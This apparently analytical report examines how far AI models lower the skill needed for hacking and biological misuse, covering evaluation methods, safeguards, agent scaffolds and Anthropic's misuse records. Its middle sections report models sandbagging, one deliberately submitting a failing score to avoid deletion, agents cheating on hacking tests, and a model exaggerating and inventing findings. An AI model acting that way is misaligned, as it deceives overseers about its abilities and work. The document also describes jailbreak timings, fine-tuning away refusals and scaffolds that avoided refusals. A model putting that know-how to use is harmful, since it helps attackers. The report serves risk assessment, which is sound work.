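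METR also described a middle group of failures, in which a fix for one task would cause trouble on another. For example, telling an agent to hurry because it runs out of budget checking every step could produce careless mistakes elsewhere. METR called the guidelines informed guesses and had not yet used them for a full evaluation. They are designed for best-effort measurement. Treating a refusal as a spurious failure makes sense when measuring what a model can do, but not when measuring what a novice can do with the public version.

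METR also measured how much elicitation improved GPT-4's performance on 195 fairly easy tasks, mostly in computing, research and question answering. In a basic scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time. After OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and use tools, it succeeded 30% of the time in the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

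OpenAI's training improved performance about as much as switching METR's best agent from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did. METR tentatively concluded that once a company has trained a model well to act as an agent, outsiders can't easily make it dramatically more capable. But METR tried only a limited set of techniques and spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model.

Larger computing budgets have since proved to matter a great deal. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with budgets of 5 million to 100 million tokens. The models could summarise their earlier work when it became too long and submit one answer after another. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, about 8% of its hacking tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. No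 model completed AISI's The Last Ones range with a budget below 30 million.

AISI also estimates the longest hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. For the leading models, this rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million, so testing only with the smaller budget would badly underestimate them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing with both large and small budgets, because large ones show what well-funded attackers could achieve and small ones show what everyone else could. The two groups become harder to separate as computing gets cheaper.

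More computing power doesn't help on every task. On a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most when an agent can check its own work. In the hacking tests, the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded, and a real attacker can also often see whether an intrusion has worked. A novice with 20 candidate laboratory procedures gets no such feedback and may be unable to tell which one is right. So repeated attempts probably lower the skill floor more in hacking than in biology.

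### OpenAI's worst-case training

Fine-tuning, which means training the model further, takes the most effort. OpenAI did this in 2025 to test gpt-oss before releasing it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the numbers (weights) that determine its behaviour. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that testing only the released version would be inadequate, because attackers could modify their copies.

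In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI took the role of an attacker modifying an open-weight model. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but was unable to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without harming its general ability. They then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on hacking challenges with access to a command line.

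The biology scores rose substantially, mostly because of browsing and the removal of refusals. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The modified version still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that task.

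The same effort hardly improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and without hints it completed none of the simulated network attacks. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing rarely helped either. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many tries against a private copy of some software, but would risk detection on a live system.

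OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified model scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on most of the company's own tests and about the same on external biology tests.

An attacker who can spend a million dollars on training is not a novice, and Wallace and colleagues say that even assembling their data probably took more expertise than a novice has. But one capable group could do the work and publish the result for everyone. Worst-case training therefore estimates what novices might eventually get from other people's work rather than what they could do alone. The finding about hacking may be out of date, because the main obstacle in 2025 was models' limited general competence as agents, which has improved a great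 deal since.

### What a failed test can rule out

A model that passes a test can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failure shows only that one attempt at elicitation didn't work. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests give lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first try and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

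The direction is reversed for the expertise floor, because a more able model needs a less skilled operator. If people with one biology course succeed, the floor is at or below their level. It could also be that low if they fail, because they might have succeeded with better prompts or tools.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) acknowledges this problem in AISI's own tests. AISI often can't fine-tune the models it examines, doesn't use the largest possible computing budgets and doesn't always build special scaffolds. METR addressed the problem in 2024 by adding a safety margin for later improvements. But it is hard to know how large the margin should be, because METR's own improvements to GPT-4 agents added 8 percentage points, while the new scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo added 66.

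Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing for misuse could work in principle if evaluators were better than attackers at eliciting capabilities. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not the intelligence services of a large state. This is fairly encouraging for studies of the minimum skill needed, which mainly concern the least skilled attackers. However, amateurs may have tools next year that experts are building now.

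A typical-user trial can support a limited upper bound. The Active Site trial, for example, put novices' success rate on the core laboratory tasks at no more than about 13%. That bound applies to how novices used those models in 2025, including their mistakes. It would not hold for novices with better instructions, and only a best-effort test can indicate how much better they might do.

Successful results also need checking because the agent may have cheated. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. If an agent finds the hidden string through a flaw in the test instead of breaking into the practice system, its score overstates its hacking ability.

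### Hidden ability and awareness of tests

Lower bounds become weaker still if a model sandbags, meaning that it does worse in tests than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied whether evaluators would notice. One team prepared five versions of a Llama model and trained some to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other versions had harmless oddities, such as switching languages, but no hidden ability. A second team had to identify which versions were sandbagging.

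The second team classified one of the five models correctly using prompting, transcripts and measurements of the models' internal activity. It suspected all three honest models and missed one that was hiding its ability. When the team could also train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every model that had been hiding its ability. Training was much less useful for identifying those models, because it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything. This hardly matters for measuring the minimum skill needed, because evaluators want the highest score they can get in either case.

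Evaluators using this method need a correct answer to the kind of task they are testing, because examples from other tests did not work. For a truly new type of attack, there may be no such answer. They also need permission to train the model, which AISI often lacks. Taylor and colleagues caution that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that deliberately hides its ability.

There is little evidence that current models do badly on purpose unless prompted to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no model that reasoned openly about doing so. But reading transcripts works only if models write down that they have noticed they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions.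 It also describes a case in which a model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's result. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if they were adjusting their behaviour to score well. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the scores in opposite directions.

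*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, reports a small experiment that seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's result. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began by mentioning a benchmark of agent behaviour. peralice calls the results very tentative. They may be compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence revealed what the test measured as well as the fact that it was a test.

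Both studies measured how models behave, and their findings may not apply to what models can do. But a model that mistakes a test of hacking skill for a test of restraint could plausibly hold back and appear less able than it is. An attacker's request might not look like a test, so the attacker might get more help from the model than the evaluators did.

### How safeguards raise the floor

Safeguards raise a model's expertise floor only if getting past them takes skill or time that some operators don't have. For a task that needs the model's help,

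chance of success = chance of getting the help × chance of success with the help

If novices would succeed 60% of the time with unrestricted help but only 30% of them could obtain it, their overall rate would be 18%. Defeating an AI company's filters also takes different skills from laboratory work, and a person may have only one of the two, as with a biologist who knows nothing about getting past filters.

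AISI measures the first part by having a red team of experts try to get past the safeguards. Its report compares two leading systems released six months apart. In both cases, the red team found a universal attack, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, and used it to get answers about biological misuse. This took 10 minutes of expert time on the first system, using a weakness that was already public. On the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

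The safeguards on the first system would hardly have raised the minimum skill needed, since anyone able to find and copy a public method could have defeated them. Those on the second would have kept out most people without specialist skills. Seven hours is almost all the time that participants in RAND's hacking trial had, but it would barely delay someone prepared to spend a year on a biological weapon. The main barrier for that person is the skill required.

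That barrier can disappear once an expert publishes an attack, because the next person may need only minutes to use it until the company blocks it. The skill floor with safeguards in place can therefore fall overnight and rise again a week later without any change in the model's abilities. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated way of finding universal attacks against the best-defended systems, so computing power may increasingly replace the expert's hours.

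The red team's hours also don't directly measure a novice's chances. A novice needs only answers to a few questions, not a universal attack, and AISI found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any attack. But someone who makes many suspicious requests may lose their account or attract police attention, a risk that a count of hours leaves out.

The 40-fold difference is not an industry-wide trend either. AISI chose biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas, and found much weaker protection in some other systems and for other kinds of request. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and the effort companies put into defences seemed to matter most. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that AISI's red team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This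 may mean protection against hacking has improved, but one figure for a different system isn't enough to establish that.

### Why open-weight models lack this protection

AISI explains that users of an open-weight model can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses found later. Removing the refusals takes some skill, but only one person has to do it and share the result. Wallace and colleagues note that modified versions of many earlier open models were already publicly available. A novice only needs to find one and run it, which takes some technical ability and, for the largest models, expensive hardware or rented computing.

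Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biological data in gpt-oss's training. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and no such reduction. In October 2026, AISI reported better results from filtering the training data of open-weight protein models, which are specialised tools for biologists. The filtering was effective and selective, but fine-tuning could potentially undo it.

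Open-weight models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep an ability from novices. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured on hacking tasks, refusals delay unskilled attackers by about that long. The delay is still useful because software owners can use the same AI to find and fix flaws in the meantime.

### Reporting the floor with safeguards on or off

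Evaluators who test only the public version of a model risk circular reasoning. The released gpt-oss scored zero on biological threats only because it refused to answer, but a company might take that score as evidence that the model was harmless and decide it didn't need strong safeguards. Weights can also be stolen, and a company can relax its filters after a test. Decisions about how much protection a model needs should therefore be based on results with safeguards off.

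However, results with safeguards off, such as those from Anthropic's Mythos Preview trials, can exaggerate the present danger from a closed model. If evaluators never measured how much skill is needed with safeguards on, a company with excellent defences would look no safer than one with none, and nobody could tell whether the defences justified the burden they place on legitimate researchers.

Publishing results measured with safeguards on could direct attackers to the weakest system. AISI leaves out the names of the systems it compares, which avoids this but also prevents customers from using the comparison to choose the safer one. Such results also go out of date quickly, so they need a date and a description of the safeguards tested.

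On balance, evaluators should report both for closed models. Combined with the two levels of elicitation, this gives four measurements:

| | Safeguards on | Safeguards off |
|---|---|---|
| Typical novice | What novices can do with the public version now | What novices could do if the safeguards failed |
| Best effort | What skilled attackers can get from the public version | The most that anyone is known to have got from the model |

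For open-weight models, the right-hand column matters most, and the best-effort test should include fine-tuning. An evaluator who can measure only one column for a closed model should also choose the right-hand one, because a new attack can make the left-hand column obsolete within a day. The right-hand results can also change as elicitation improves, but a patch from the company can't make them safer.

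Four human trials would be very expensive. A cheaper option is to run the novice trial with safeguards off, have a red team test the safeguards separately, and combine the results. But this requires guessing how novices would fare against safeguards that experts took seven hours to defeat. Randomly assigning novices to the same model with or without safeguards would measure the difference directly. Such a trial would be safe to run if it used a harmless task that triggers the same filters.

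## How agent scaffolds replace operator skill

An agent scaffold automates decisions that a chatbot user has to make, such as what to try next and whether the last step worked.

### What a scaffold does during a long task

A language model only produces text. The scaffold sends it a prompt describing the goal and the available tools, runs whatever command the model writes, adds the output to the prompt and asks for the next step. Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, call this a loop of thought, action and observation. It can run for hundreds of steps, and the scaffold has several jobs that would otherwise fall to a person:

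| Function | What the scaffold does | Human skill it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Has the model write a plan, or offers it a menu of sensible next steps | Knowing how such a task usually proceeds |
| Running commands | Passes the model's commands to a computer, or turns a general request into exact commands | Using specialised tools correctly |
| Reading results | Returns the output to the model, sometimes after picking out the important parts | Interpreting technical output |
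| Keeping track | Stores findings and summarises earlier steps | Taking notes and remembering the overall aim |
| Recovering from errors | Returns error messages, or has a second copy of the model check the work | Finding the fault, and knowing when to change course |

Keeping track of an attack matters because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that ran 108 commands while attacking a practice network. One command returned more than 30,000 characters, mostly file locations. They think such clutter makes models lose track of the plan.

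Improving an agent's software can help more than improving its instructions. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment in which long-term memory raised an agent's success rate by 5.6 percentage points and new tools raised it by 3.3, while changes to the standing instructions alone lowered it by 2.3.

### The Incalmo toolkit

Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built practice networks of 22 to 50 computers and let models attack them through a plain command line. The models did badly, even with a prompt that an expert had helped to write. In the runs the researchers analysed closely, between 47% and 90% of the tasks the models attempted were irrelevant to the goal, and the models often made mistakes in the relevant ones.

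With the Incalmo toolkit, the model chooses among five general actions, such as scanning a network or moving to another computer, instead of writing exact commands. Conventional software carries out the actions, and other programs record what the agent has found and work out which network routes are open. The model still needs to know roughly what to do next, but the toolkit supplies most of the technical skill.

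Using Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers obtained at least one important file or computer in 37 of 40 networks with Incalmo and in three with the command line. They counted a network as a success if any of five attempts worked, but with Incalmo all five worked in 28 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

The toolkit mattered more than the size of the model. On a subset of ten networks, small models with Incalmo succeeded in nine, while larger models with the command line succeeded in two. When the researchers removed the five general actions but kept the rest of the toolkit, none of the ten models they tried succeeded in any network. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also failed in all three networks where it had to work out the commands for every action itself. So the models could plan an attack reasonably well but needed software containing human expertise to carry it out.

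The networks had no defenders, and every attack relied on known flaws. Anthropic acknowledges that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. This may matter a great deal, because Incalmo found nothing when another team tried it on a real network.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which ten security professionals and several agents looked for flaws in a university's network of about 8,000 computers, with the university's permission. The researchers scored each finding by its technical difficulty and seriousness.

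The researchers' own scaffold, ARTEMIS, has one model supervise others, each with instructions written for its job. It checks findings before submitting them. The researchers ran one version that used only GPT-5 and another in which several models took turns supervising copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

| Scaffold and model | Score | Rank out of 15 | Professionals it outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, several models | 95.2 | 2 | 9 of 10 |
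| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 7 | 5 of 10 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | 11 | 2 of 10 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 14 | 0 of 10 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | 15 | 0 of 10 |

With GPT-5 as the model, changing the scaffold moved the agent from behind every professional to ahead of half of them. The best professional scored 111.4. The exact ranks are uncertain because they come from single runs, and IT staff who knew about the test approved actions they would normally have blocked.

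The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional at $60. Lin and colleagues say some versions cost $18 an hour, but that is the price of the GPT-5 version, which came seventh.

Nine of the second-placed version's 11 findings were valid, but only six of the GPT-5 version's 11 were. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight professionals found through one. But because ARTEMIS worked from the command line, it found a flaw in an old server that the professionals' browsers would not open.

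When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. It could evidently do the technical work but didn't always look in the right place, so an operator who knew where to look could have improved its results.

ARTEMIS hardly helped on short tasks. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with the simpler CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. They had expected little gain, since ARTEMIS improves planning and organisation but doesn't add knowledge of hacking.

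The scaffold also affected refusals. Claude Code refused the university task, but ARTEMIS encountered no refusals even though it used some of the same models. A packaged scaffold may therefore reduce the skill its users need to deal with safeguards, as well as the skill they need for hacking.

### What the operator still has to supply

An agent still needs someone to choose a target and describe the job. For *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular built ten practice websites with flaws based on real incidents. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them in Irregular's scaffold. When the researchers directed an agent to one website at a time, the models solved nine of the ten challenges, most for under $1 per success.

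The researchers then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to find whatever they could. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, while the human tester concentrated on promising signs. But a success still cost no more than $10, so an attacker with little skill at choosing targets could compensate with a small amount of money.

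In both versions of the test, retrieving a hidden string showed the agent that it had succeeded. The researchers observed that without such a signal, agents exaggerate minor findings and struggle to tell what matters. An operator attacking a real system may have to judge which findings matter.

Wiz and Irregular also describe an investigation of a real security incident. An agent spent an hour and about 500 actions on three web addresses the researchers gave it, and found nothing. A human investigator then searched more widely and found the cause in about five minutes. The comparison favors the investigator, who had watched the agent fail and knew what not to try. But it shows how poor starting information from an operator can limit what an agent finds. A novice is more likely to provide poor information and less likely to notice its effect.

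The student in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* had a similar experience with Cybersecurity AI, an early hacking framework. Using it mostly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, she solved four of the five competition challenges. She had found hacking contests overwhelming because she didn't know how to start, and the framework gave her an overview of possible approaches and a sequence of steps.

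On three of the challenges she solved, she was about as fast as the average contestant who answered a survey, or faster. The fourth, meant for beginners, took her seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8 hours. The framework could not use a debugger correctly, so she had to do part of the work by hand. When a scaffold handles every step but one, the skill needed for that step can be the minimum needed for the whole task.

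She failed the remaining challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts, though only one of the four surveyed contestants who tried it had solved it. She had about six years of IT experience and co-wrote the study, so her results are weak evidence of how people new to computers would do. The same framework failed in Singer and colleagues' practice networks, even with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.

### Building a scaffold and using a packaged one

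Building these scaffolds took skill. Incalmo has about 8,000 lines of code and draws on expert knowledge of how attacks proceed. An operator who had to write something similar would need to be a good programmer who also knows hacking. Once somebody publishes a working version, the next operator only has to install it, choose a target and pay for the model.

The skill required can therefore drop suddenly without a new model, because once a scaffold is published, operators no longer need to know what its builder knew. In Singer and colleagues' experiment, the same model succeeded in three networks without the toolkit and in 37 with it. A new scaffold can also improve many existing models at once, so the tests a company ran at a model's release may be out of date.

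The drop will be smaller if the tool is hard to run. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 13 open-source hacking frameworks and found that some existed only as code, often without instructions for running them. The researchers had to work out how these operated from the code and test runs. A beginner would probably have given up, so publishing a scaffold's code doesn't always make it a packaged tool.

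Novices may not need elaborate frameworks. Peng and colleagues also tested two general coding agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, with only simple prompts. On challenges worth 130 points over two runs, they scored 72 and 69, more than most of the specialised frameworks. Expert material sometimes made a framework worse. One improved from 42 points to 57 when the researchers removed its database of hacking knowledge, which had often led it towards the wrong kind of attack.

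Coding agents are much easier to install and use than research code, because companies want millions of ordinary programmers to use them. This helps explain how RAND's researchers could solve their hacking challenges with Claude Code and plain requests. It also means the most important scaffold for unskilled attackers may be a commercial product that nobody designed for hacking.

The tool must also suit the model and the target. Singer and colleagues got meaningful results with Incalmo only from closed models, though open-weight models have improved a great deal since. Incalmo's failure on the university network suggests that a tool can sharply reduce the skill needed in situations its builders prepared for but hardly change it elsewhere.

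### Separating the model from the scaffold

Like RAND's retest, *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) changed both the model and the scaffold. It compares an older hacking tool that needed a person in the loop with a newer autonomous one, but the tools also differed in memory and in how they ran commands. Its researchers therefore call the progression descriptive rather than causal.

A two-way design would separate the effects of model and scaffold by testing every combination. Researchers would recruit novices and randomly assign each of them to an old or new model, in a chatbot or an agent. Everyone would get the same task, time limit and level of safeguards. The results might look like these invented success rates:

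| | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 20% |
| New model | 15% | 70% |

Here the new model adds 10 percentage points to novices' success rate in a chatbot, and the agent scaffold adds 15 points with the old model. If the effects simply added up, novices using the new model in an agent scaffold would succeed 30% of the time. They succeed 70% of the time, so the other 40 points come from combining the two. If the floor requires a 50% chance of success, only the two changes together lower it to the novices' level.

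A study that tested only the old model as a chatbot and the new model as an agent would measure a rise from 5% to 70%, no matter how well the old model would have done as an agent. If the old model had reached 65% in the agent scaffold, the scaffold would account for nearly the whole rise, and the old model would have been almost as dangerous as the new one all along. Companies would then have a strong reason to retest old models whenever a better scaffold appeared.

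The design needs many participants because the estimate of the combined effect depends on all four groups. With 50 people in each group, the 40-point estimate would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Running the agents without people would be much cheaper but would measure only best performance.

The choice of scaffold could also bias the result. *DCAS* (2026) reports that every model its researchers trained further did worse in at least one scaffold they did not use in training. A scaffold made for the new model might therefore make the old one look weaker than it is. Testing several scaffolds would reduce this risk.

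Anthropic has published a similar comparison, though it used models without human operators and a plain command line instead of a chatbot. In a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave up when it had only the command line but stole all the data with the Incalmo toolkit. The newer Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with only the command line in two of five attempts, so on this network a better model could partly replace the toolkit.

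### Whether newer models need less scaffolding

The Equifax result suggests that elaborate scaffolds could become unnecessary as models improve. The security expert Bruce Schneier highlighted it in January 2026 in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quoting Anthropic's statement that barriers to using AI in fairly autonomous hacking were "rapidly coming down". But without the toolkit, Sonnet 4.5 still could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks Anthropic tested.

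Bouchari and colleagues tested the effects of the model and the scaffold separately on 30 web hacking challenges. In the same simple scaffold, GPT-4.1 solved nine challenges in at least one of three runs, and GPT-5 solved 19. Adding a planner and an evaluator, which checks each action before the agent takes it, made GPT-5 more reliable. It still solved 19 challenges in at least one run, but the number it solved in all three runs rose from 12 to 16.

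Evidence from other kinds of tasks is mixed. *Harness Engineering* notes that a leading model with a deliberately minimal scaffold solved about 74% of a well-known set of programming tasks, and suggests that extra complexity brings diminishing returns. *DCAS* describes training that moved planning from the scaffold into the model.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models in three scaffolds on general research questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, more than the smaller Claude models' accuracy did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the easier questions, Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by only 3 points.

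Those figures exclude runs affected by a software fault. If those runs are counted as failures, Opus's gaps were 14 points on the harder questions and 13 on the easier ones, so the contrast between harder and easier questions largely disappears. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which could explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5's accuracy varied by only about 6 points across scaffolds on the harder questions, so the effect depends on the model as well as the difficulty.

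Most plausibly, any particular task needs less scaffolding as models improve, while tasks at the edge of a model's ability still benefit from more. If a new model can complete an attack with a standard coding agent, the minimum skill an operator needs no longer depends on a specialist publishing a toolkit. For harder attacks, a well-made scaffold could still lower that minimum abruptly.

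## What recorded misuse shows about attackers' skill

Real attackers, unlike trial participants, choose their own targets, tools and hours, so records of real misuse are a useful check on the trials. If agents have reduced the expertise hacking requires as much as RAND's retest suggests, those records should include unskilled people doing work that used to need professionals.

### A year of banned accounts

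*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated detection and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The analysis leaves out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify.

The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue divides attacks into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and lists techniques for each. The researchers recorded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques across all 14 tactics.

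Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the attacker's intent, technical skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 depended on how much the model could contribute to the harm and on the type of access, with agents such as Claude Code scoring highest. The last 30 were for actual or potential impact. Claude graded the attackers' skill based on their prompts and tools.

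The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves, but the mix of techniques changed somewhat. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common, while phishing became 8.6% less common. Most people still used AI mainly to prepare attacks, and 67% had it write malicious software. Only 54 accounts used it to move from one computer to another inside a network, but their average risk score was 56, compared with 47 overall.

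Skill made little difference to the range of techniques attackers used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Investigators have traditionally treated a wide range as a sign of an advanced attacker, because somebody had to learn each technique. A wide range is a much weaker sign of skill when a model can carry out most of the techniques on request. The skill rating also correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

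These figures are weaker evidence of a falling floor than they look. They count only the techniques people used Claude for, and an expert may do much of an attack without it, so the true difference in range could be far larger than four. The data also include no attackers from before AI for comparison. Guru and colleagues suggest that 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but that is a judgement from experience. Most importantly, the floor depends on whether attackers succeed, and using a model for a technique doesn't mean that the technique worked. Two attackers could attempt the same 16 techniques with very different success rates.

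The rise in risk is ambiguous too. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Detection could explain the whole rise only if riskier accounts became about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to less risky ones. That is a big change for one year, but it is possible if investigators were concentrating on serious cases. The score also includes the model's ability to help, so a new model could raise it even if the attacker and the request stayed the same.

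Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are moving towards riskier work without becoming more skilled. They report seeing more low- and mid-skilled people using AI in live operations, but don't say how many more, the figure that would matter most for the expertise floor.

### Cases at different levels of skill

Individual cases give a better idea of what the operators could do before they had AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. The other cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

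| Operators | What they could already do | What the model supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | Run a professional spying operation and build an agent scaffold | 80–90% of the hands-on hacking |
| Hacking group that included two computing students | Some had formal training, and one had worked as an intern at a security company | Round-the-clock searches for software flaws, reconnaissance and programming |
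| French-speaking activist working alone | Uncertain | Attack code, custom software and coordination of several agents |
| Weapons developers in Yemen | Work on rockets and carry out a test firing | Guidance software |
| Bird flu researcher | Plan and carry out virology research | Help with study design, data analysis and writing |

The state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its members chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude Code did most of the rest. In one sequence of steps, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. But the model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the members had to check its output, which a novice might not have known how to do.

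The group was already well resourced and professional, so the campaign shows AI replacing skilled labour rather than making unskilled people capable. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups might now be able to do the same, but in November 2025 this was still a prediction. The later analysis gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues think the campaign stood out because its scaffold let the model link the stages of an attack with little human input.

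By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that anyone could download free hacking frameworks that offered much of the same scaffolding. The lone activist, who used one, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics in the spring of 2026 and got into at least 14, partly through an undocumented software flaw. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious threats. However, a skilled programmer working alone could have left the same record. If this person was already an expert, AI let one expert make more attacks but may not have increased the number of people able to make them.

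The students' case is more informative because Anthropic learned about their education and work experience instead of inferring their skill only from what they did with Claude. One was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, confirmed them in its own laboratory, and broke into an education company and a retailer. Such results used to suggest an experienced team. The case is consistent with the minimum skill needed having fallen to that of a good computing student, but talented students sometimes found serious flaws before AI, and these students had colleagues whose skill is less clear.

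The best evidence about attackers who don't understand the systems they attack comes from criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. According to Anthropic, the operators often set a general goal and left the details to the AI, without directly understanding the systems they had entered. One breach went from first access to large-scale theft within hours. The operators still knew how to choose victims, sell data and extort money, which a beginner would have to learn.

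None of the weapons cases involved obvious beginners either. Anthropic describes three operations in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four of the six developed weapons software or designs, and the operators of those four already had relevant expertise and access to hardware. The Yemeni group used several copies of Claude as a small software engineering team, giving each copy its own job. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. In Russia, a freelance team tested drone swarm software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards.

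These developers could use AI to supply a skill they lacked or had too little of. A person with no background in rocketry would have had the same programming help but would still have needed the rest of the team and the rocket. The other two cases, one of procurement and one of intelligence gathering, involved research and paperwork that people in those jobs already knew how to do.

The same report describes five biology cases, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them intended harm. Anthropic's filters limited one of them, a bird flu researcher, to its weakest models, and the company judged that the help those models gave was mostly clerical. A newer model, Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses for another user in about an hour. That may have saved an expert a good deal of time, but it is almost no evidence of whether a novice could do the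 research.

### Why these records can mislead

The records contain only people Anthropic caught. The company observes that attackers who reveal a harmful purpose are often unsophisticated, since more careful ones can hide it. The banned accounts may therefore overrepresent careless attackers relative to skilled ones. The published cases probably have the opposite bias, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones. Neither group would include a novice who asked a few questions, got nowhere and left.

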